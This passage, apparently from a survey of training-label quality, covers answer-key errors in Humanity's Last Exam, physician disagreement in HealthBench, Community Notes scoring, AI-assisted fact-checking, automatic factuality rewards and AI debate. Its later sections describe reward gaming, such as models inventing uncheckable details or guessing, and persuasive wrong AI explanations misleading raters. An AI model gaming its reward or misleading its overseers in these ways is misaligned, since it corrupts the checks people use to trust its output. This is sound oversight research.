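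Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects, had similar trouble with its answer key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, attracted by a $500,000 prize fund and the chance to be co-authors. A question went forward only if leading AI models of the time failed it. People with graduate degrees then reviewed it, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the full solution.

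Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep those whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got past the models. If 5% of all attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer and all of these got past the models, they would make up 27% of the questions that reached the human reviewers. The real error rate among the attempts is unknown, but it must have been higher among the questions that passed the filter.

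In a later audit, Phan and colleagues recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions, then discussed any flagged errors with the students and the question writers. They estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if they counted every question on which even one expert dissented. Much of the dispute over the error rate is therefore about how many experts must disagree with an answer before it counts as an error.

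Experts may gain more from sharing evidence than from voting. On several questions in the same review, one expert knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. A majority vote would have overruled that expert, but discussion let the others see the evidence and change their minds.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole test using outside specialists, AI models and a final round of expert review. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, either because the experts still disagreed or because nobody available had the right knowledge. Many of the revisions corrected only the accompanying explanation, so the 668 are not the only questions whose official answers were right.

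One of the corrected questions concerned a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the larger model would accept a draft from an exact copy of itself. The original official answer was "slightly less than always", because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is "always", because the question was about the method in theory. People who understand the subject gave both answers, and the first may describe what an engineer would observe.

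After Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or official answers of faulty questions, GPT-5.2's score on those questions rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models in their main comparison gained at least 30 points. Part of that gain may be circular, because the researchers used AI models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were faulty and how to repair them. The new key may therefore favour answers that models tend to give. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested, though its competitors' models gained about as much.

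These errors matter more as models improve. If 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%. For a model that scored 75%, more than half of the missing points could be due to errors in the answer key. Using such a key as a training reward would teach the model to repeat those errors.

### Doctors judging medical answers

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so experts have to judge their quality directly. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians read a health conversation and a model's reply, then mark whether the reply meets a criterion, such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had exactly two judgments, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of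 cases overall.

The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two who assigned verdicts at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. The actual agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.37.

Of the variation in the physicians' verdicts, 81.8% depended on the particular case, 15.8% came from differences between criteria, and 2.4% came from differences between individual physicians. This suggests that they did not disagree mainly because some were stricter than others. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking habits reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also did not seem to disagree less about cases in their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had marked, so they could have missed a real effect.

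Missing information did raise disagreement. A separate panel of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by whether they left anything uncertain.

| What was uncertain | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself | 13.4% |
| Something that more context or clearer wording could settle | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed, and so agree on whether a reply says so. But if the user has not mentioned their age or how long they have had a symptom, physicians have to imagine the missing details and may imagine different patients. Developers can reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, but most of it would remain, because these categories explain only about 3% of its variation.

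Some of the rest may come from physicians who would not give the same verdict twice. HealthBench's data cannot show this because no physician marked the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging the verdicts of several physicians would help with that kind of inconsistency, but HealthBench usually has only two per case, which is too few to help much.

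*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had two separate groups of physicians mark replies from 23 model runs on 250 cases. One group had 90 members, mostly residents still in training, and the other had 45 more senior doctors. The researchers describe the agreement between the groups as substantial but uneven. They then had GPT-5.1 apply the same criteria, and its verdicts scored 0.779 against one group's and 0.738 against the other's, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers considered these scores realistic given how far the physicians differed among themselves.

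An AI judge that agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another would be a cheap replacement for them in labeling data. It would not necessarily be more accurate, because it could have learned the same mistakes. Its agreement with doctors also can't show whether it is more accurate than they are, because any correct verdict the doctors missed counts as an error.

### Agreement across political camps

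X's Community Notes combines ratings in a way that discounts one kind of shared error. Volunteers write notes to add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its published scoring model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

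Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is higher for users who rate most notes generously. The two f terms place the user and the note on a single line of viewpoints. The model estimates these positions from the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, and puts people who like the same notes close together. If the user and the note are on the same side, the product of the f terms is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's support that a shared viewpoint cannot explain. X's basic rule is to publish a note when i_n reaches 0.40, if enough people have rated it.

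The model estimates all these numbers together, and a penalty keeps them small. The penalty is heavier for the i terms than for the f terms, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp (f_u = +1) and 20 to the other (f_u = −1). To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the penalty and assume all raters are equally generous, with μ = 0.2.

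| Note | Average rating, larger camp | Average rating, smaller camp | Average of all raters | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one camp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Liked by both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary average would rank the first note higher because the larger camp can outvote the smaller one. X's model would publish only the second. This rule also makes the system harder to manipulate. Allen and colleagues had warned that letting volunteers choose what to rate could invite coordinated attacks, but here a group that votes as a bloc mostly reveals its own viewpoint.

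The rule measures whether a note appeals to both camps, not whether it is true. A note falsely saying that Linus Pauling was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes could score well, since neither camp has a partisan reason to object. An accurate note about a disputed election could fail because one camp rejects it. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) identifies polarising topics as the weak point of such systems for this reason.

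The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 209 of the posts (74%), X was not showing an accurate note to all users. That share cannot be generalised to the whole site, because the group chose one of the most divisive subjects. Some notes may also have had too few ratings to be shown. But the finding does show that the lack of a public note is poor evidence that a post is accurate or that a proposed note was wrong.

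In 2025 researchers from X and several universities proposed using these ratings to train AI models to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would draft notes, volunteers with differing views would rate them alongside notes written by people, and the model would learn to write notes that get support across those views. People would still decide which notes appear. A reward model could also learn to predict the ratings, so training would not have to wait for volunteers to judge every draft.

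This reward would be better than a count of thumbs-up clicks in one respect, because a model could not raise its score much by appealing only to the larger camp. It would still tend to miss errors that both camps share. The researchers acknowledge that polished but inaccurate notes could get enough support to appear. A model could also learn to favor safe subjects and mild wording, since an accurate but unwelcome correction would score lower than an uncontroversial one. To reward accuracy as well, a developer would have to check a random sample of notes, including unpublished ones, against evidence independent of the votes.

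*Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that community efforts are valuable but cannot replace professional fact-checkers. Community ratings probably can't replace expert judgments as training labels either. Cross-party support could help a developer spot partisan verdicts, but it is too weak a test of truth to serve as the gold label.

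### When the model knows more than the expert

Expert raters correct most of the tendency to reward plausible answers over true ones when a question has a definite answer that ordinary raters don't know, as in much of GPQA. They help less when the question leaves out information they need, as in HealthBench, because each expert makes different assumptions about what is missing. The developer then has to fix the question, and whoever rewrites it makes part of the judgment that the rater used to make.

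Human feedback can also introduce errors once a model is more accurate than the people checking it. Suppose a model is right about 90% of true-or-false claims in some field, an expert is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. The model alone will be right on 18% of claims (0.9 × 0.2) and the expert alone on 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so they will disagree on 26%. If the developer trains on the expert's verdicts, about 69% of the corrections (18/26) will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

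A second, equally accurate expert would help if the developer corrected the model only when both experts disagreed with it. If the experts made mistakes independently, they would both be right on 64% of claims and both wrong on 4%. They would both oppose a wrong answer from the model on 6.4% of claims and a right one on 3.6%, so 64% of the corrections would now be improvements. But the model's other wrong answers, on 3.6% of claims, would go uncorrected, and experts trained on the same textbooks would share more mistakes than this calculation assumes.

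Asking experts for evidence helps more than adding votes, because a weaker expert can still recognise a decisive paper or a faulty step in a proof. For each disputed claim, the developer could record the evidence each expert relied on and share it with the other experts before they give a final verdict. Unsettled claims could have their own label, as in the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, where Zhai and colleagues noted why each of the 689 unresolved questions was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

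## Raters with search tools and AI assistants

Ordinary raters can use evidence too, but finding it takes time that a developer may not want to pay for. The developer can save them time by supplying web pages, selected quotations, an AI system's explanation, or just its verdict. The more the developer supplies, the less the label depends on the rater's own judgment. At the extreme, a machine checks the answer without a human rater.

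### Passages and explanations

Raters with a search engine do not always use it. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, and the workers still missed most of the errors. Some developers make searching compulsory. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules at Skywork AI, a company that publishes reward models. Its annotators must use a search engine whenever a comparison involves fact-checking. They may also consult AI assistants, but they may not rely on them entirely and must make the final judgment themselves.

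In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check, half of them true. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also received the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time. Another group received a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs. This group was right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those who read the paragraphs.

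On average, the explanations were as good as the evidence and much faster to use. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and its explanations did harm on those claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
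| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read no explanation. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed anything odd. Many of them were judging whether the explanation sounded true rather than whether the claim did. They wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

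People who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes, an American politician, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The claim was true, and ChatGPT's own explanation gave details that confirmed both parts. More capable models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave raters with fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

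Showing people both the explanation and the paragraphs did not solve the problem, and it took them slightly longer than reading the paragraphs alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, they scored 43% with both and 54% with only the paragraphs. Each figure comes from only about 70 judgments, so the gap could be due to chance. Showing one explanation for why a claim was true and another for why it was false reduced over-reliance, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. For example, it supported a claim that Joe Torre had the third-most wins of any baseball manager by repeating that he was third, when he was fifth.

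### An assistant for checking Gemini's sentences

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and people had written those claims as puzzles. Jain and colleagues ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Their 475 unassisted raters could search the web. A single rater agreed with the gold label on 75.1% of sentences, and a majority vote of about five raters agreed on 80.6%, though an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority in the same experiment. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks, agreed on 87.7%.

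For each sentence, the researchers ran the AI 50 times, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as a measure of the AI's confidence, and the AI was right more often when this share was higher. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed, the AI was right on 60.5% and the majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

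The researchers next tried to help people with the hard sentences. The AI's output consisted of search results, quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts, and its confidence. The researchers showed different combinations of these to separate groups of raters. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row.

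| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only evidence shown without reasoning or verdicts raised overall accuracy by more than chance could explain. Search results without the selected quotations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations. Showing raters two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, did not help either.

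Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong fell by an amount small enough to be chance. Three sentences of reasoning with citations can persuade a rater because they look like a completed check, while the word "Inaccurate" alone offers no argument. The researchers' software ensured that the selected quotations, unlike the reasoning, came word for word from web pages. A quotation can still lead a rater to the right verdict when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

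Laziness is a poor explanation for raters' over-reliance on the AI. They spent longer on a sentence with each form of help than with none, and they saw warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's output could be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. The bonus made unassisted raters somewhat more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

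### Why the benefit faded

The researchers then collected more ratings with the selected evidence, about six per sentence, and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. Combining them with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study.

Evidence may explain only part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the second group included people who had taken part in earlier rounds. With practice, unassisted raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% accuracy on all sentences at the start to 82.7% in a later round. On the hard sentences, an unassisted rater now scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that individual raters with evidence had scored in the 91.3% experiment. Combining the practised raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy when the raters worked unassisted and 90.5% when they had evidence,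 so evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

On the hard sentences, seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made practised raters less accurate. They scored 70.0%, about four points below those who saw none of it. This is probably because the raters had improved while the AI had not. A beginner loses little accuracy by deferring to an assistant that is right 60.5% of the time, but a practised rater loses more. The evidence probably stopped helping because practised raters could find it themselves.

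Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and a better AI would change these results again. So a developer who tests an assistant once, with new raters, cannot assume it will still help a year later.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The gold labels in this study were human judgments too. Three raters with special training in fact-checking each called a sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but even a small error rate would affect the AI's measured accuracy. If 5% of the gold labels were wrong and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to those errors, an AI that agreed with 87.7% of the labels would actually be right about 92% of the time.

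Errors in the gold labels might also favour people over the AI. If a sentence misled the trained raters, it probably misled many ordinary raters too, and their shared mistake would count as a correct answer. The combined system's first advantage over the AI comes from about 30 sentences, so a modest number of shared mistakes could account for much of it.

When scoring, the researchers also counted "Unsupported" and "Disputed" as "Inaccurate", so a rater who correctly reported that good sources disagree about a sentence got the same score as one who thought it was plainly false. "Can't confidently assess" always counted as a mistake. These choices make accuracy easy to calculate, but they mean the study cannot show whether help makes raters better at recognising what nobody knows.

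### When to show a verdict

The results from both studies suggest when a verdict is worth showing. Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of claims. Then:

Accuracy with help = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

The next table applies this formula to AIs of different quality, using the figures from Jain and colleagues. It assumes that people's accuracy in each situation would stay the same, which is only roughly true because the researchers measured it on unusually hard sentences.

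| AI's own accuracy | People with evidence | People with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Showing people the AI's verdict is the best choice only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 76%. Below that range, people do better when they see the evidence and judge for themselves. Above it, the verdict helps them more than the evidence does, but the developer would get better labels by using the AI's verdicts directly. With the figures from Si and colleagues, the range is 70% to 73%. ChatGPT's verdicts in their experiment were right 78% of the time, which is above that range, so people who read its explanations were less accurate than the verdicts alone.

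A developer should therefore decide who judges each claim before deciding what help to give. This requires knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Tasks where the AI's confidence is a poor guide

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of problems. They drew questions from existing tests of specialist knowledge, factual research, reading long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. On the 952 questions in the main test, the majority vote of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. Sending people the questions the AI was unsure about raised accuracy to 69.3%. The study was much too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from no gain.

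People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's stated confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception tests, it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

For questions on which the AI had low confidence, the researchers also tried showing people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though this difference could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from people adopting answers the AI already had right. People also tended to settle on the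 first suggestion even when the second was correct.

In another form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and answered those it was sure of. People answered the rest without seeing an overall answer, and the AI combined the results. This helped with long documents and factual research but failed completely on deception. In one case the AI split a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the chatbot was being deceptive. Each test contributed only about 15 questions, so the sizes of the gains and losses are very uncertain.

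All the participants were members of the public, and many of the questions needed specialist knowledge, so experts might have added more. But on factual questions that an ordinary rater might check, the gap was similar to the overall gap. On a test that required web research, the AI scored 86.7% and the majority vote of human raters scored 69.4%.

### How an automatic checker works

If an AI system checks facts better than most raters, a developer may prefer to let it do the whole job. The best-known procedure is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for false statements by AI models, the original version used GPT-3.5 and Google Search. Applied to the long answer about Linus Pauling, it would work as follows:

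1. A language model splits the answer into single facts, such as "He received the chemistry prize in 1954".
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone: "Linus Pauling received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954".
3. It removes facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It searches the web for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

A search for the first person to win two Nobel Prizes would quickly turn up Marie Curie, so SAFE should reject that claim and accept the other three. Unlike a hurried rater, it checks innocuous-looking claims as carefully as suspicious ones. But it would also accept the misleading reply that Curie was the only winner of the 1911 chemistry prize, because that is true. Like the questions about gardening, checking each fact separately misses what is wrong with the reply as a whole.

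SAFE then combines the verdicts into a score. If an answer contains T claims, of which the evidence supports S:

Precision = S / T

Recall = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here K is the number of supported facts a reader is assumed to want. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 30, of which 20 are supported. If K is 20, the first answer scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.80, despite its ten unsupported claims. If K is 10, the first scores 1.00 and the second still scores 0.80. Evidence about the claims cannot show which K is right.

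*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested whether a fact-checking tool based on SAFE could improve preference labels. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges the same pairs with planted errors that human annotators had judged. The humans were right about 77% of the time, excluding the 18% of verdicts that were ties. GPT-4o was right 63% of the time when simply asked to pick the better answer, and 81% of the time with the fact-checking tool.

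Much of that improvement was possible without searching. The same model scored 78% with longer instructions, which included writing its own answer before comparing the other two, and adding the tool raised this only to 80%. Writing an answer first presumably makes a judge recall what it knows about the subject and look for differences. An 18-point gain from a tool may partly reflect how poorly the developer had instructed the judge before.

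The tool can also repeat errors from its sources. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the language model alone judges the search results, with no separate check on whether the pages are reliable. The tool could also be a distraction. In nine of the 30 failures the researchers examined on other kinds of task, the system had chosen the wrong tool. It sometimes checked the facts in a pair of answers when the better answer was a refusal to help with something unsafe.

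### Checkers as the training reward

An automatic checker can also score the policy's answers during training, without a human label for each answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two such rewards as baselines. One gives credit for each supported claim, and the other is all or nothing.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, developed the claim-by-claim reward at Meta. They used VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only claims that someone could verify. In its original form it took about two minutes to check an answer, and the researchers reduced this to under five seconds by running many steps at once. They cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. Their training run produced about 16,000 answers, so human checking would have cost about $64,000 and taken far too long. Their reward was:

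Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third, a score from a language model judge, rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on different combinations and tested it on six sets of questions.

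| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Adding the reward for relevance gave the best overall result. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, while supported claims rose. Without that reward, the model with the best factual score gave the least useful answers, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Earlier methods that rewarded only precision had often produced short answers that limited errors by making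 few claims.

The researchers did not have people check any of these results. They also trained the model with their faster version of VeriScore and tested it with the original. The two versions used different language models to do the checking, which gives some protection, but a weakness common to both versions would have raised the score without improving the answers.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the all-or-nothing reward. An answer earns 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reward reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. On short questions where the model could say "I don't know", it cut the share of wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. General helpfulness scores hardly changed, whereas they fell by 22.8% under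 a claim-by-claim VeriScore reward.

This reward gives "I don't know" full marks, like the accuracy score in the Curie example, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the model from always abstaining. Because a right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, ideal training would leave the ratio between them unchanged and only make wrong answers rarer. If a model starts with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, a 5% chance of saying "I don't know" and a 55% chance of being wrong, removing every wrong answer would make it right 89% of the time and abstain 11% of the time. On a question it initially got right only 5% of the time, with the same 5% chance of abstaining, it would abstain half the time. The model therefore abstains more on questions it is less likely to answer correctly, without anyone having to label those questions.

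The two rewards treat unverifiable claims in opposite ways. Suppose the Pauling answer added that he wrote his Nobel lecture on a train, and no web page mentioned this. VeriScore would count the claim as unsupported even if it were true, but the all-or-nothing reward would let it pass even if the model had made it up. A model could exploit the all-or-nothing reward by inventing details too obscure for any page to contradict. Such inventions cannot explain the whole improvement in long answers, because the researchers' test counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it.

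### Attempts to repeat the gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods of this kind, including Meta's, but could not fully reproduce the published results of any. When they trained the same Llama model with each method and tested them all in the same way, they found almost no improvement over the original model. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it may seem, because the researchers trained only small add-on parts of the model and ran Meta's method for a tenth of its published training steps.

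Their study is more useful for the side effects it found. On 1,000 short factual questions, the original model was right on 3.4% and declined to answer 81.2%, which leaves 15.4% wrong. After the shortened version of Meta's training, it was right on 5.2% and wrong on 53.4%. Without its terms for detail and relevance, the reward formula gives 0.5 to a true one-claim answer and 0 to either a false one or "I don't know". It therefore rewards guessing, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. The preparatory training may also have contributed to the increase in wrong answers. Another method rewarded matches with short reference answers, and the model learned to answer in a few words even when asked for a biography.

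About two-fifths of the long answers also contained claims that were true but did not address the question, and removing those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The original model's answers had the same problem, so the checker's higher scores for extra facts did not create it. But a reward that increases with such claims does not train the model to leave them out.

The choice of sources mattered more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. *FactAlign* (2024), one of the five methods, had replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money and reported that this made very little difference. Its evidence was a high correlation between the two sets of counts, which is possible even if one source supports far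 fewer claims. It also searched all of Wikipedia rather than one article. In both cases, a true claim counts against the model if the chosen source leaves it out.

Two of the researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If it accepted and rejected equal numbers of claims, it would accept about 73% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones, so J, the measure of label quality that Rad and colleagues propose, would be about 0.69. Random errors at that rate would only slow training, but these errors are unlikely to be random, because the true claims that VeriScore rejects are probably those that few web pages discuss. A model trained on VeriScore's verdicts would learn to prefer well-documented facts, even when a less familiar one would answer the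 question better.

The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers for covering a checklist of facts prepared in advance and for making claims that a truthfulness reward model rates as reliable, so it needs no searches during training. This uses far fewer resources, but the checklist contains only facts that the original model had already expressed correctly. The reward can therefore teach a model to state what it knows, but it provides no way to recognise anything else as correct.

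### What people still have to judge

People can still help with claims where the AI is unsure, provided its confidence tracks its accuracy and the raters see evidence instead of conclusions. In the DeepMind study, the AI was unsure about 15% of sentences. That share will probably shrink as AI checkers improve, and Xu and colleagues found hardly any benefit with a newer model.

Sending only uncertain claims to people also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 that no person would have checked. To find such errors, a developer has to check some confident verdicts at random, and ordinary raters are not accurate enough for this. In a random sample of 82 confident verdicts (5%), about six would be wrong. A rater who is right 80% of the time would correctly object to about five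 of those six, but would also object to about 15 of the 76 correct verdicts. The developer would need people who are more reliable than the AI on those sentences and who record their verdicts and sources before they see its answer.

Those careful checks are most valuable for testing the automated checker. The audit by Amatya and colleagues covered only 300 claims, but it showed that VeriScore's rejections were much less trustworthy than its acceptances. A developer could correct for this by penalising rejected claims less. Skywork AI similarly uses its annotators' verdicts to find where its reward model goes wrong, and also as examples for the AI systems that label most of the data.

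The checker's verdicts also depend on people's decisions about which sources count, whether an unsupported claim should be penalized as much as a false one, how many facts a good answer needs, and whether a set of true statements answers the question. Developers make these decisions once, in a formula or a set of instructions, and the checker then applies them to every answer. A developer who chooses the wrong source therefore spoils every label that depends on it, rather than the single label a rater would spoil by misjudging a source.

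## Raters who judge a debate

An AI assistant that argues for one verdict can persuade a rater of a falsehood, partly because nobody argues back. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding an opponent. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes debate as a way to help people choose good answers they could not easily assess on their own. The proposal depends on false answers being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, debaters win more often by arguing for the truth, and a judge can reward true answers without being able to find them alone.

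### One debate

Suppose the question is again who first won two Nobel Prizes. The first debater names Linus Pauling and gives the dates of his prizes. The second names Marie Curie, who won in 1903 and 1911. The first debater has to explain away these earlier dates, so it claims that the 1903 prize went only to Curie's husband and Henri Becquerel. The second debater quotes the official list of winners, which includes her in the 1903 entry. The judge looks up that entry and picks Curie.

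The judge was asked about the whole history of the prize but only had to check one line of a list. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, explain that debate is meant to break hard questions down in this way until it reaches a claim the judge can evaluate directly. The judge never establishes that nobody won twice before Curie, but a preference pair does not require that, because the label records only that Curie is a better answer than Pauling.

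This works only if the opponent knows that the answer is wrong. If both systems had learned that Pauling was first, the one assigned to argue for Curie, the correct answer, might argue badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested models on questions of opinion and found that they were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Debate may therefore favour whatever the debaters believe, which is the truth only if they are well informed.

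The opponent also has to be able to find the flaw. In a long argument with one bad step, an honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest side can win without doing vastly more work than the dishonest one. The proof assumes the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors about individual steps do not overturn the conclusion.

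Finally, the judge has to check the disputed point. A judge who ignores the list of winners and picks the more confident debater again rewards plausibility.

### Early experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, many of which used questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single debater argues for an assigned answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the story from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debates between AI systems helped, and human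 judges did better than AI judges. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

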